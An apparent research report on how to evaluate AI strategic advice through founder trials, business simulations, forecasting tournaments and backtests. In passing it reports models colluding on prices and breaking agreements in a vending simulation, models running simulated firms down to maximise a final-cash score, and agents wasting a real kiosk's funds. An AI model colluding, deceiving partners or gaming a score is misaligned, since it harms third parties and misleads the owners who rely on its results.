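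Camuffo and others later ran a larger replication, with 759 firms in four trials, and found that the training made founders more likely to give up their idea. That can be a good result, because dropping a bad idea early saves money and years of work. The trials are the best evidence that a way of making decisions can improve results, but they involved very young firms, which can test an idea with a few dozen customers. A company deciding whether to build a factory can cheaply test some of its assumptions, such as demand at a given price, but not how rivals will respond once the factory is open.

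### What only looks rigorous

The research supports asking two questions about AI advice. The first is whether the advice includes the assumptions the plan depends on, a test for each and the results that would change the recommendation. This is the closer of the two to what the trials taught. The second is whether the AI used relevant information about the company and analysed it before reaching a conclusion. The evidence for this is weaker and comes only from Dean and Sharfman. Both sets of evidence concern what people did, not what a document contained. Founders learn from customers when they test an assumption, and a model doesn't gain that knowledge by recommending the test.

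Many other features are easy to count but have no measured link to the results of advice. So and Imas used a coding sheet to record how many of five stakeholder groups a recommendation mentioned, whether it compared cutting a budget with not cutting it, and how strongly it hedged. Such a sheet is reasonable for describing how answers differ but would be a poor way to score advice, because a model can mention employees, customers and competitors in one sentence without considering any of them.

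The same goes for historical comparisons. *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (2025) found that GPT-4 retrieved many possible analogies, while people were more precise in choosing those with the same underlying causes. A plan that cites ten companies may look better researched than one that cites two, even if eight of the ten have nothing useful in common with the client. In the experiment reported in *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, 348 people evaluated start-ups, and using an LLM significantly changed how they represented the problem, though such a change isn't necessarily an improvement.

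Apparent thoroughness is weaker evidence of quality in advice from an AI system than in advice from people. A human team needs days to work out three alternatives properly, so a detailed comparison is at least evidence of effort. An LLM can write one in seconds, and if developers reward models for including alternatives and caveats, every answer, good or bad, will soon include them.

It also matters whether caveats reach the person who decides. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, argues that a decision can be poorly grounded even when every contributor did competent work, because assumptions and doubts disappear as analysis becomes a summary and then a board paper. A company can check for this by listing the caveats in the original analysis and counting how many remain in the paper the board approves. Hill's argument is theoretical, and he offers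 no data on whether boards that keep these caveats in mind get better results.

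## Simulated companies

Researchers can test a plan on a simulated company and see a result, instead of relying on an expert's prediction of whether it will work. Business schools have long used simulations for teaching. The player sets prices and budgets for a fictional company, software calculates the year's sales and profit, and the player moves on to the next year. An AI system can play eight simulated years in minutes, and the researcher can then restart from the same position.

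### Replaying the same decision

A researcher can restart a simulation to run the same company with and without the advice, then subtract one result from the other. Real clients never see what would have happened under the alternative. If the software has no random events, the same decisions always lead to the same result, so one run of each plan is enough.

Where there is luck, the researcher can give both runs the same luck. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026), in *CEO-Bench*, built a simulated software company with separate random number generators for different parts of the market, so that a decision in one area does not change the luck in another. If the results of two such runs have a correlation of ρ, the number of pairs needed to detect a gain of δ is

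n = 2σ²(1 − ρ) × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ δ²

In the earlier example, where σ was 1, detecting a 5% gain in profit took about 6,300 real firms in each group. With the same σ and a correlation of 0.95, a simulation would need about 314 pairs of runs. Chen and colleagues' most successful run cost $265 in model fees, so 628 runs at that price would cost about $167,000. They ran each model three times.

In the simulations described here, the model makes every decision itself, which is not quite the same as giving advice. To measure the value of advice, a person or another model would have to run the company with and without the adviser, and be free to ignore the advice.

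### The battery company

Allen and McDonald used Back Bay Battery, a common exercise in business courses. The player manages a fictional battery maker for eight simulated years. At first, about 80% of its revenue comes from an established type of battery and 20% from supercapacitors, an emerging technology. Each year the model received the information a human player would see and replied with 14 numbers: a sales forecast and a price for each technology, and spending on five kinds of research for each.

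The manager never has enough money for all the research. In the standard version, the research budget cannot exceed 3% of forecast revenue, so an optimistic forecast allows more research spending. But the game ends early if sales fall 50% short of the forecast in any year, or if the manager loses money three years in a row. Around the fourth year, foreign competition cuts sales of the established battery. Supercapacitors need several years of focused research before many customers want them, and then sales can grow very quickly.

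A manager who ignores supercapacitors can make large profits but usually ends with a weaker company than at the start. A manager who moves to them too early runs out of money. The best results usually come from protecting the old business while making modest early investments in the new one.

Some models had probably read about the exercise in training. To make it harder to recognise, the researchers rewrote the briefing, renaming Back Bay Battery as EnergyCo and supercapacitors as Quantum Storage Cells. When they asked six models how to win at Back Bay Battery, four gave detailed answers that matched the teaching materials. None gave a useful answer about EnergyCo. The new name alone therefore doesn't prompt recall, but a model that reads the whole briefing might still recognise the case from its structure.

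The composite score combines three results: total profit, total revenue, and supercapacitor revenue in the final year, which the researchers leave out of total revenue. They rescale each result as

scaled result = (result − lowest in the data) ÷ (highest in the data − lowest in the data)

and take the plain average of the three. A run that came top on everything would score 1.

Allen and McDonald tested 34 models and compared them with the first attempts of 249 MBA students. Early models such as GPT-3.5 scored far below the student average, but by early 2025 several models had passed it. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, followed by its o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. But GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did better on most other tests, scored below the students, as did Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 at the end of 2025. These models tended to make good profits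 from the established battery and neglect supercapacitors. Some also lost their jobs early more often.

Newer models are not consistently worse. According to the version dates in the paper, o3 is as old as o4-mini, and Claude Sonnet 4 is a month newer than both. A model's size or training may matter as much as its age. The newest models in the paper date from December 2025, so the "recent regression" on the project's results page, *BBB Benchmark*, concerns models that are now about a year old.

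### How the scoring rule picks the winner

The ranking depends on how much profit counts relative to growth. Suppose one model concentrates on the old business and another balances the two, with these scaled results:

| | Profit | Revenue | Supercapacitor revenue | Score with equal weights | Score with 60% on profit, 20% on each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (old business) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
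| Model B (balanced) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

Model B wins with equal weights. Model A wins as soon as profit counts for more than about 47%, with the rest split equally.

The rescaling can also change the models' ranking. Suppose the lowest supercapacitor revenue in the data is zero, and a new run triples the previous record. A's and B's supercapacitor scores then fall to about 0.03 and 0.20, and A moves ahead overall, 0.44 to 0.43, even though neither model's actual results have changed.

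Allen and McDonald warn that the score depends on the weights and should be read alongside the three separate results. Equal weights also favour growth more than they seem to, because the two revenue results tend to rise together. Among the AI runs, supercapacitor revenue had a correlation of 0.76 with total revenue but only 0.20 with profit. If all three results varied by the same amount, the composite score would have a correlation of 0.93 with total revenue and 0.70 with profit.

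The dismissal rule also affected the rankings. In a version where no model could lose the job, GPT-5.2 came first and o3-mini dropped noticeably. Much of o3-mini's earlier success had come from cautious pricing that kept it in the job, and less from backing supercapacitors. GPT-5 and o3 still made high profits but little revenue from supercapacitors, so the dismissal rule doesn't explain why they neglected the new technology.

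Changing the instructions had an even larger effect. In the original prompt, the researchers asked only for the year's decisions and gave no goal. When they told the models to maximise revenue from the emerging technology while keeping the existing business profitable, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better, but models such as o3-mini spent too much on supercapacitors and lost their jobs much sooner. Newer models now tended to score higher than older ones, although the average score fell.

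### Good strategy or the expected answer

Clayton Christensen, who developed the theory of disruption, created the exercise with Willy Shih. The theory holds that successful companies often fail because they keep serving their existing customers while a technology that starts out worse improves and takes over. In the exercise, the new technology can always succeed if the manager funds it well.

Real managers don't know in advance whether research will pay off. If research costs €10 million and returns €40 million when the technology succeeds, it is worth doing only if the chance of success is above 25%. A model that estimates the chance at 15%, because many promising technologies fail, would be right to refuse on that estimate but would score poorly in this game. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* similarly objects that simulations test performance against known payoffs rather than foresight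 about uncertain events.

The comparison with students has the same weakness. The students were taking a course that covered disruption, so they had a good idea of what the exercise was about. Neither they nor the models had a stated goal, and maximizing profit was a reasonable one to choose.

Still, the score has some basis outside theory. A buyer would pay less for a company whose only product is becoming obsolete, so any sensible score has to give some weight to the future. Researchers could avoid choosing that weight by running the simulation for another ten years under a standard manager and adding up the profit. They could also create versions in which the new technology stalls. A good strategist would invest more when the early signs were better, whereas a model that had only learned the theory would invest in every version.

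The problem is more obvious in another test, also called CEO-Bench. In *Can LLMs Be CEOs?*, Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave five small models 13 scenarios in which a chief executive moves money between business units after conflicting advice from four colleagues. A program scored each plan, including its boldness, against profiles that the researchers considered acceptable. The models scored lowest on boldness, between 58 and 70, and the paper lists defaulting to caution in unclear situations among the typical failures. But the score doesn't depend on whether a bolder plan would have earned more. The paper cites a McKinsey study in which companies that moved more capital between units created more value, although those companies may have moved more because they had better opportunities.

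### What models advise and what they choose

Romasanta and colleagues tested models including GPT-5, and nearly all of them favoured the long term in a forced choice, however urgent the company's situation. But in the battery simulation, GPT-5 suspended research on the new technology because it would take too long and did not suit current customers.

The two findings are partly about different things, because a company can plan for the long term by improving its existing product. But ChatGPT also leaned towards exploring new opportunities, so that difference doesn't fully explain the gap for OpenAI's models.

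Another likely reason is that favoring the long term in a forced choice requires no sacrifice. In the simulation, money spent on supercapacitors can't go to the battery that earns most of the money, and three years of losses end the game. The stated preference may also be weak, since the order of the options had a large effect on the answers to five of the seven dilemmas, including this one. Reversing the order made ChatGPT 19% less likely to give its usual answer.

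GPT-5 might also have aimed for long-term growth but failed to work out how to achieve it. It improved only slightly when the prompt was changed to tell it to pursue the new technology, which offers some support for this explanation.

The gap seems to come from the change in the question, from a general one about companies to a specific one with prices, deadlines and a limited budget. It doesn't seem to be a gap between words and actions, because GPT-5's written explanation in the simulation matched its budget. Researchers could check this by giving a model the same battery briefing many times, asking for a general recommendation in half the runs and a budget in the other half. Neither study did this. Until someone does, a company should ask its AI adviser for a budget, because a general statement of principle is a poor guide to what the budget will contain.

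### The car company and the pandemic

An earlier experiment shows how much a single event can affect the result. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) describes a simulated car company that 344 people ran between February and July 2024. One of the researchers had founded the firm that designed the game. According to Heise's *AI as boss*, the players were students from Asian universities and managers from a South Asian bank, and the game used real data on the American car market. The researchers compared GPT-4o with the two best students and the two best managers.

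GPT-4o did better than these people on almost every measure, including product design and cost control. Then the game reproduced the slump in car sales during the pandemic. GPT-4o had pursued growth and profit so hard that it could not adapt, and the managers had made the same mistake. The virtual board dismissed both sooner than the students, who had expanded their companies more carefully.

The experiment used only one old model and one shock. The best four of 344 players are also a high standard, and some of them probably ranked that high by luck. But the experiment shows that a simulation without a crisis can give a high score to a strategy that would not survive one. The designer decides whether and when a crisis occurs, and nobody knows how often one should occur to match the next ten years of a real industry.

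### Results from 2026

More recent simulations give the model far more to do. In Chen and colleagues' simulated software company, each model starts with $1 million and no customers and has 500 days to make as much cash as it can. It can set prices, buy advertising, fund research and negotiate with large customers, and it has to infer what customers want from sales records and social media. The researchers made fixed rules determine almost everything that happens, to avoid a weakness of an earlier simulation in which a model could gain by making unrealistic promises to an LLM playing the supplier.

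They tested 16 models. Only three finished above $1 million even in their best run:

| | Cash at the end of the best run | Runs that went bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Simple program with fixed rules | $15.8 million | not reported |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.4 million | 0 of 3 |

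The comparison favors the simple program, because the researchers tried many settings of it and kept the best, while each model had three attempts. The program's success shows that a steady policy can work in this market, but not that a newcomer would find such a policy.

A model's best run also doesn't show its risk of failure. GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in its other two runs, so an owner with only one company might not choose it. All the runs used the same random seed, the number that determines the simulation's chance events, so the ranking might differ in another simulated market.

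The scoring rule is also a problem because it counts only cash on the last day, so a model can score well by running the company down. GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left by day 420, and Claude Opus 4.8 lost all of its customers around the middle of its best run. Claude Fable 5 kept its customers into the final week, but on day 469 it forecast that weekly operating spending would fall from $35,000 to $14,000 within three weeks. Such a cut makes sense in a game that ends on day 500 but could ruin a company that keeps operating.

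The score also depends on the software around the model. Claude Fable 5 took fewer actions and did worse in Claude Code than in the researchers' own simple software, and so did GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. A company that buys one of these models inside a different product therefore can't rely on the published score.

Vending-Bench 2, from the company Andon Labs, simulates a year of running a vending machine business and scores the final bank balance. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives Andon Labs' estimate that a good human strategy would make about $63,000, far more than the best models on its list. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, in a version with competing machines. The models had started to coordinate their prices by email, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price,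 then soon undercut it. Agreeing on prices with competitors is illegal in most countries, but the score counts only money and does not penalize it.

### Do simulation scores predict real results?

*A Longitudinal Study of the External Validity of a Business Management Game* (Wolfe and Roberts, 1983) followed business students who had each run a simulated firm. Of the 142 students, 82 answered a survey five years after graduating. Those who had done better in the game tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.27, so game results accounted for about 7% of the variation in salaries. The links with promotions and salary growth were not statistically significant. An earlier study by Norris and Snyder, which the paper cites, found no link between game results and careers.

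Students who did well in the game also had better grades, so part of the link may reflect general ability. Game profits still helped to predict salary, though, after adjusting for grades and test scores. *Peer Group Indicators Of The External Validity Of Business Games* reports a similar five-year study, in which students whose teammates had rated them as influential later had higher incomes or larger raises. These findings concern people's careers, not the results of the firms they worked for. They are also weak evidence about AI. A student who wins a business game is probably clever and hard-working, which helps in any job, but a model may do well in a game without the other abilities a capable person would bring to a real company.

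A direct test would give real firms advice from models with different simulation scores, but no such trial appears to exist. Detecting a 5% difference in profit between firms advised by a high-scoring model and those advised by a low-scoring one would again take thousands of firms. Checking a whole ranking would be harder, because with ten models the correlation between simulation scores and real results would have to exceed 0.63 to be statistically significant, even with perfect measurement of the real results.

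The closest real-world counterparts to these simulations are a few shops run by AI. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) describes a shop run by an AI system from Anthropic that lost money at first and later did better. The shop got a newer model, new instructions, more tools and new roles at the same time, so nobody knows which of them helped. In another trial, AI agents ran a vending kiosk in a newspaper's offices, starting with $1,000. Futurism reports that they ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. A newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, later beat its rivals in the simulated version, but the two results can't be compared because a different model had run the kiosk. Having the same five or six models run both simulated and real kiosks would be an inexpensive first test, though stocking a kiosk is much easier to undo than building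 a factory.

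## Forecasts scored against events

Real events are a harder test of an AI adviser than a simulation, because the designer of a simulation decides what happens in it. An adviser that makes forecasts can be tested against real events within weeks. A plan to enter the Polish market may take ten years to pay off, but it depends on expectations about the near future, such as whether the regulator will grant a licence by June or a rival will cut its prices before Christmas. If the adviser gives a probability for each event, the client can soon compare the probabilities with what happens.

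Scoring a forecast also doesn't require the client to work out how it would have done without the adviser. The client only has to check whether the event happened, such as a rival cutting its prices. One plan can contain dozens of forecasts, so luck averages out faster than over a handful of big decisions. However, accurate forecasts don't guarantee good recommendations. An adviser may correctly predict a price war and still suggest the wrong response.

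### Two ways to keep score

For probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An adviser who says there is an 80% chance that a rival will cut its prices scores 0.04 if the rival does and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

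Exaggeration makes the expected score worse. If an adviser believes the chance is 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21. Reporting 90% gives:

0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.25

An adviser that raises a client's hopes to earn a good satisfaction rating would therefore do worse on this measure.

Many strategic questions ask which of several options will do best. Rank correlation suits these better, because it compares a predicted order with the actual one. If there are no ties, the formula is:

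rank correlation = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of options and d is the difference between an option's predicted and actual rank. Suppose an adviser ranks five products from 1 to 5, and their sales put them in the order 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four products are one place out, so Σd² is 4 and the rank correlation is 1 − 24 ÷ 120, or 0.8. A perfect forecast scores 1, and random guesses average zero.

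### Thirty crowdfunding campaigns

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Felipe Csaszar, Aticus Peterson and Daniel Wilde used rank correlation to compare models with people. They chose 30 American technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in autumn 2025. All had launched after the models' training data ended, and nobody yet knew how much they would raise. An LLM condensed each campaign page to about 500 words and left out the product's name, the money raised so far and the backers' comments.

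Each model compared every pair of the 30 projects twice, with the order reversed the second time, for a total of 870 comparisons. The researchers then ranked the projects by how many comparisons each one won. A group of 346 managers split the same comparisons, three per person. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects from printed summaries while on camera, without AI or search engines. The researchers published all the predictions online before the results were known.

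| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) | 0.74 | 79% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 | 78% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers, pooled | 0.19 | 56% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% |

Thirty projects are a small sample, so the 0.74 needs a margin of error. A standard approximation converts the correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly normal, with a standard error of 1 ÷ √(n − 3):

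½ × ln(1.74 ÷ 0.26) ± 1.96 ÷ √27 = 0.95 ± 0.38

Converting the limits back gives a 95% interval from about 0.52 to 0.87. Even the bottom of that range is far better than guessing. But the interval is too wide to show which leading model is best, since the GPT-5 family scored between 0.67 and 0.71.

The same calculation gives the best investor an interval from 0.11 to 0.70, which overlaps with the model's. Comparing the two directly is more precise because both ranked the same projects, and it gives a p-value of 0.063. The model clearly beat the managers' pooled ranking (p = 0.001), but the evidence that it beat the best investor is only suggestive.

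The 0.74 was also the best score among about twenty models, so luck probably contributed to it. In a second round with 26 new projects and no human forecasters, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.63 and the high-effort version of GPT-5 scored 0.69. These second-round scores are better evidence of skill than the original 0.74.

Rank correlation gives a mistake in ranking two failed projects as much weight as a mistake in ranking a failure and a major success, but an investor cares mostly about the major successes. The researchers' figures imply that the five most successful projects raised about 88% of all the money, so the researchers also measured how much of that money went to each forecaster's own top five. The managers' picks received 85% and the best investor's only 50%, although the investor had the better rank correlation. This result depends heavily on who picked one particular project, which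 raised about 41% of the top five's money. A company that makes one or two large bets has the same problem, because an adviser who is right about most options can still be wrong about the one that matters.

Predicting a campaign's success suits a language model well, because backers decide largely from the same page that the model reads in condensed form. Judges in the Nigerian competition had to predict how firms would do over three years, and their scores didn't predict which non-winners would survive. Money raised in a month is also an incomplete measure of a venture, because a company can raise $400,000 and still fail to deliver the product.

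### AI and skilled human forecasters at the end of 2026

Larger tests cover politics, economics, technology and many other subjects. They usually compare AI systems with superforecasters, people who had some of the best records in earlier forecasting tournaments. One such test, ForecastBench, keeps adding new questions about future events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, then the best model tested on ForecastBench, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. A forecaster who gave every actual outcome a probability of 68% would score about 0.101, and one who gave 72% would score about 0.081.

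By July 2026, AI systems had nearly closed the gap with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. Cassi's system breaks a question into parts, searches for current information and combines several models' forecasts. It ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets and similar platforms.

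The superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, however, so the institute had to adjust statistically for differences between old and new questions. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids this problem by giving professional forecasters and AI bots the same new questions each season. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of leading bots scored −20.03 against the professionals, on a scale where zero means equal accuracy. In spring 2026 it scored −1.25. Wilson (2026) reported a summer score of −0.26 in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* on 1 December.

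The p-value for the summer result, 0.935, implies a 95% interval from roughly −6.6 to +6.1. That rules out a gap like the one in 2025, but either team could still have a modest lead. If scores vary between questions as much as they did in the spring, detecting a true gap of 1.25 would take about 1,650 questions, and the two teams had only 99 in common.

The best AI systems are therefore about level with skilled human forecasters on short-range questions with clear answers, but the average system is worse. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, and four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. General models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), so a client shouldn't assume that a general chatbot forecasts as well as the best systems.

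Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the superforecasters on ForecastBench worked largely alone, rather than in their usual teams, and hardly updated their forecasts. It also notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown. The company has an obvious interest in the matter, and the Metaculus results answer its objection about old human forecasts, but the concern that GPT-4.5 copied the market prices is serious.

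*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) analyses ForecastBench's scores as of 11 August. After allowing for the number of tests, Dominus found that none of the benchmark's 527 forecasters had demonstrably beaten the market price it was given. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

Strategic questions seldom have a market price for a model to copy, since no market shows, for example, the chance that customers will buy a product the client hasn't announced. But copying can't explain all of the models' success. The Kickstarter summaries gave no sign of how much money a campaign had raised. Several AI systems also did at least as well as superforecasters on the many ForecastBench questions that come from data series instead of markets. A client could test whether an adviser can forecast without market prices by scoring it only on questions about the client's own business, such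 as next quarter's orders from a particular customer.

### Longer horizons

Most of these questions had answers within months. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls it an open question whether LLMs' calibration, or how closely their probabilities match how often events happen, extends to vaguer questions about the distant future. Open Philanthropy notes that a proper experiment would take at least ten years. Most arguments on either side rely on a few famous successes or failures.

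The best long-range evidence comes from human forecasters. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. In both years, the experts estimated the probability that particular countries would declare that they had nuclear weapons. In 1997, they also estimated the probability that national borders would change.

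*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* gives accuracy as an AUC. For nuclear weapons, this is the chance that forecasters gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen country that acquired them than to a randomly chosen country that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ordering scores 1. On the 25-year nuclear forecasts, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89. Scores on border forecasts were lower, but still at least 0.75.

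Some things are predictable 25 years ahead, but Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a chance. Many of the comparisons were easy. For example, almost anyone would have rated North Korea a greater nuclear risk than Ireland. AUC also measures only whether the probabilities are in the right order, so a forecaster who doubled every probability would get the same score. The researchers list as limitations their small samples, a flawed probability scale and too little time for the forecasters to think.

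Their results partly answer whether short-range skill carries over to longer horizons. Specialists outperformed generalists on short-range questions about nuclear weapons, and their advantage grew with the horizon. On borders they had no such advantage, and accuracy fell faster as the horizon lengthened. This suggests a client should first check whether an adviser does better than an informed outsider on short-range questions about the same subject. With only two subjects, though, the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

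General forecasting skill doesn't guarantee an advantage even over a few years. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about risks such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. On the 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, the two groups did equally well, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

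Both people and models can misjudge fast-changing technology. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous open questions in mathematics, within the year, and it did. One miss could be bad luck, but repeated errors in the same direction are a warning for a company planning around a new technology.

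A client can at least check whether an adviser's long-range probabilities are consistent with its short-range ones. If an event has the same chance f every year, independently of earlier years, then

chance within T years = 1 − (1 − f)^T

A 5% chance each year that a large rival enters the market becomes 40% over ten years. People often underestimate how quickly such risks add up. An adviser that gives 5% for next year and 10% for the next decade should be able to explain why the risk will fall so sharply. If it can't, the client has found a fault in the plan without waiting ten years.

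### What will happen and what an action will cause

Someone who puts $50 into a Kickstarter campaign hardly affects how much it raises, so a good forecast is almost all the advice that person needs. A board deciding whether to build a factory would change the company's future by building it, so it needs to know how the company would do with the factory compared with how it would do without it.

Two conditional forecasts, one for each decision, can mislead when the decision reveals something that the forecaster doesn't know. Suppose a forecaster has to give the chance that a company's profit will be higher in three years, but only the directors have seen the order book.

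| | Strong orders | Weak orders |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this order book | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that the board approves the factory | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of higher profit with the factory | 60% | 20% |
| Chance of higher profit without the factory | 70% | 30% |

The factory lowers the chance of higher profit by 10 percentage points whatever the orders are like. But boards mostly approve factories when orders are strong, so approval is good news about the orders:

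chance of higher profit if the board approves = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 52%

chance of higher profit if the board refuses = 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 38%

Both forecasts are correct, and no forecaster with the same information could get a better average Brier score across many such companies. But a board that mistook the 14-point difference for the factory's effect would build it and harm the company. The Belgian study of consulting had a similar problem, because firms that hire consultants may already be changing in other ways.

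Showing the forecaster the order book would solve the problem in this example, because the two forecasts would then be 60% and 70% for a company with strong orders. Alexander describes a general version of this remedy that forecasting experts suggested. The AI makes conditional forecasts for many combinations of circumstances, and the client compares cases that differ only in the decision. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations. It would be absurd to ask people for that many forecasts, but an AI can make them easily. The method still fails if the list omits an important circumstance, such as a director's private doubts about the chief engineer. One company already does something like this, but no one has studied how well it works.

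AI systems that do well on ordinary questions may not do equally well on conditional ones. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found in late 2025 that they did significantly worse on conditional questions. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on such questions, but this was their opinion, and the institute was still preparing a proper benchmark.

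The institute is using the strategy game *Freeciv* for causal forecasts. Researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what difference it makes. As with the simulated companies, the game's rules may not resemble those of a real market.

Randomized trials provide real outcomes for scoring causal forecasts. For *Forecasting Long-Run Causal Effects* (2024), Bernard and Schoenegger collected 25,980 forecasts from 511 people about the short-run and long-run effects in seven trials that had followed participants for at least five years. According to Manifund's *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, the forecasts could be scored without waiting a decade because the trials had started years earlier and their later results were about to become available. When people made the long-run forecasts, only early results were available, typically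 from about two years after a trial began.

Experienced forecasters and academics predicted the effects better than lay people, which suggests that general forecasting skill helps in predicting long-run effects as well as events. But beating lay people is a weak test, and seven trials cover only a small range of the effects that actions can have.

*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) examined a larger set of shorter-range forecasts, covering 100 research projects, and found that people overestimated the effects on average, as the consultants in the Belgian survey did. The average forecast still predicted well which effects would be larger. Expertise in the field didn't improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. The study didn't test AI advisers, but if their forecasts follow the same patterns, a client should average several forecasts of a plan's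 benefit and then reduce the result.

### Tests on past decisions

Researchers can avoid the wait by testing an AI adviser on past events, a method called backtesting. For example, they can describe a company as it stood in 2012, ask the adviser what will happen to it, and compare the answer with the record. A backtest can cover ten or fifteen years in an afternoon.

The weakness of testing a model on past decisions is leakage, which occurs when the test's answers appear in the model's training data. Text up to 2025 includes how the big decisions of 2012 turned out, so a model trained on it may be recalling those outcomes rather than predicting them. Telling the model to ignore everything after 2012 doesn't help much. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues which found that models instructed to forget later events don't behave like models that never learned about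 them.

Search engines can leak answers too, even when the researcher sets a date limit, for instance because a website has updated an old page. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a system that scored 0.108 on two past rounds of ForecastBench, slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.111. Its developers found leaks in 1.65% of its search results. If a leaked answer cuts a typical question's score from 0.111 to zero, leaks on fewer than 3% of the questions would account for the whole 0.003 lead. Since a system may read many search results for each question, leaks could easily have affected that many. The backtest therefore doesn't show that the system was as good as the superforecasters.

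Even the choice of cases can reveal the answer. Someone building a test in 2026 is more likely to remember companies that collapsed or became enormous than those that changed little, so a model could score well by predicting a dramatic outcome every time. Researchers can prevent this by drawing companies at random from a list from the period being tested, including those that have since disappeared.

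Disguising the company, as Allen and McDonald did with the battery maker, makes recall harder, but it hides only the names. A model asked in 2026 about an anonymous phone maker in 2007 still benefits from training data written after touchscreens became standard.

Live tests like the Kickstarter tournament remove the problem, provided the forecasters submit their answers before the outcome. Testing a model only on events after its training data ends works nearly as well, as long as its search tools can't reach the answers. But both methods make long-range forecasts hard to score. If a model's training data ends a year before the test, the longest forecast that can be scored is one year, and scoring a ten-year forecast in a live test takes ten years.

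A more ambitious remedy is to train a model only on text from before a chosen date. A model trained only on text written through 2010 could advise on decisions made in 2011, and researchers could compare its forecasts with fifteen years of results. Such a model would be a working version of Felin's thought experiment about a model trained on the texts of 1633.

A model trained only on text from before a chosen date will probably be weaker than current ones, because much less text survives from that period. Knowledge of later events can also reach it through misdated documents, later corrections to old articles, and examples written by the people who train it to answer questions helpfully, since they know what happened next. Most importantly, a good result from this model would support trust in a current adviser only if the researcher could show that forecasting skill improves steadily with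 general ability, for example by training several such models of different sizes.

Even a backtest with no leakage cannot show what would have happened if a company had made a different decision. If a company built a factory in 2011 and the model would have advised against it, the record covers only what happened with the factory. A backtest can therefore score the model's forecasts of what followed the company's decision, but not its advice to decide differently.

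Past randomized trials avoid this problem. In June 2014, the policymakers predicted the results of the Colombian consulting trial. A model trained only on text from before that month could predict them too, and researchers could score both sets of predictions against the results up to 2022. One trial would be a weak test, so researchers could add the seven that Bernard and Schoenegger used, for which people's forecasts already exist.

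## Early indicators and how to test them

A forecast of an adviser's long-run effect depends on the forecaster's judgement. Researchers can instead use data from earlier companies to see how early measures, such as first-year sales, were related to late results, and then predict the outcome of a trial that has just begun from that relationship.

### When an early measure can replace a late one

Many fields have this problem. An introductory post on a World Bank blog gives the example of school programmes, where researchers typically report a rise in test scores, although what matters is whether the children later find better jobs. In medicine, a cancer trial may measure tumour size after a few months because survival takes years to observe.

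In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out a condition for using an early measure in place of a late result. Once we know the early measure, also knowing who received the treatment must not improve our prediction of the late result. If first-year profit margin meets this condition, we should expect the same year-five profit from two firms with the same first-year margin, even if only one of them had an adviser.

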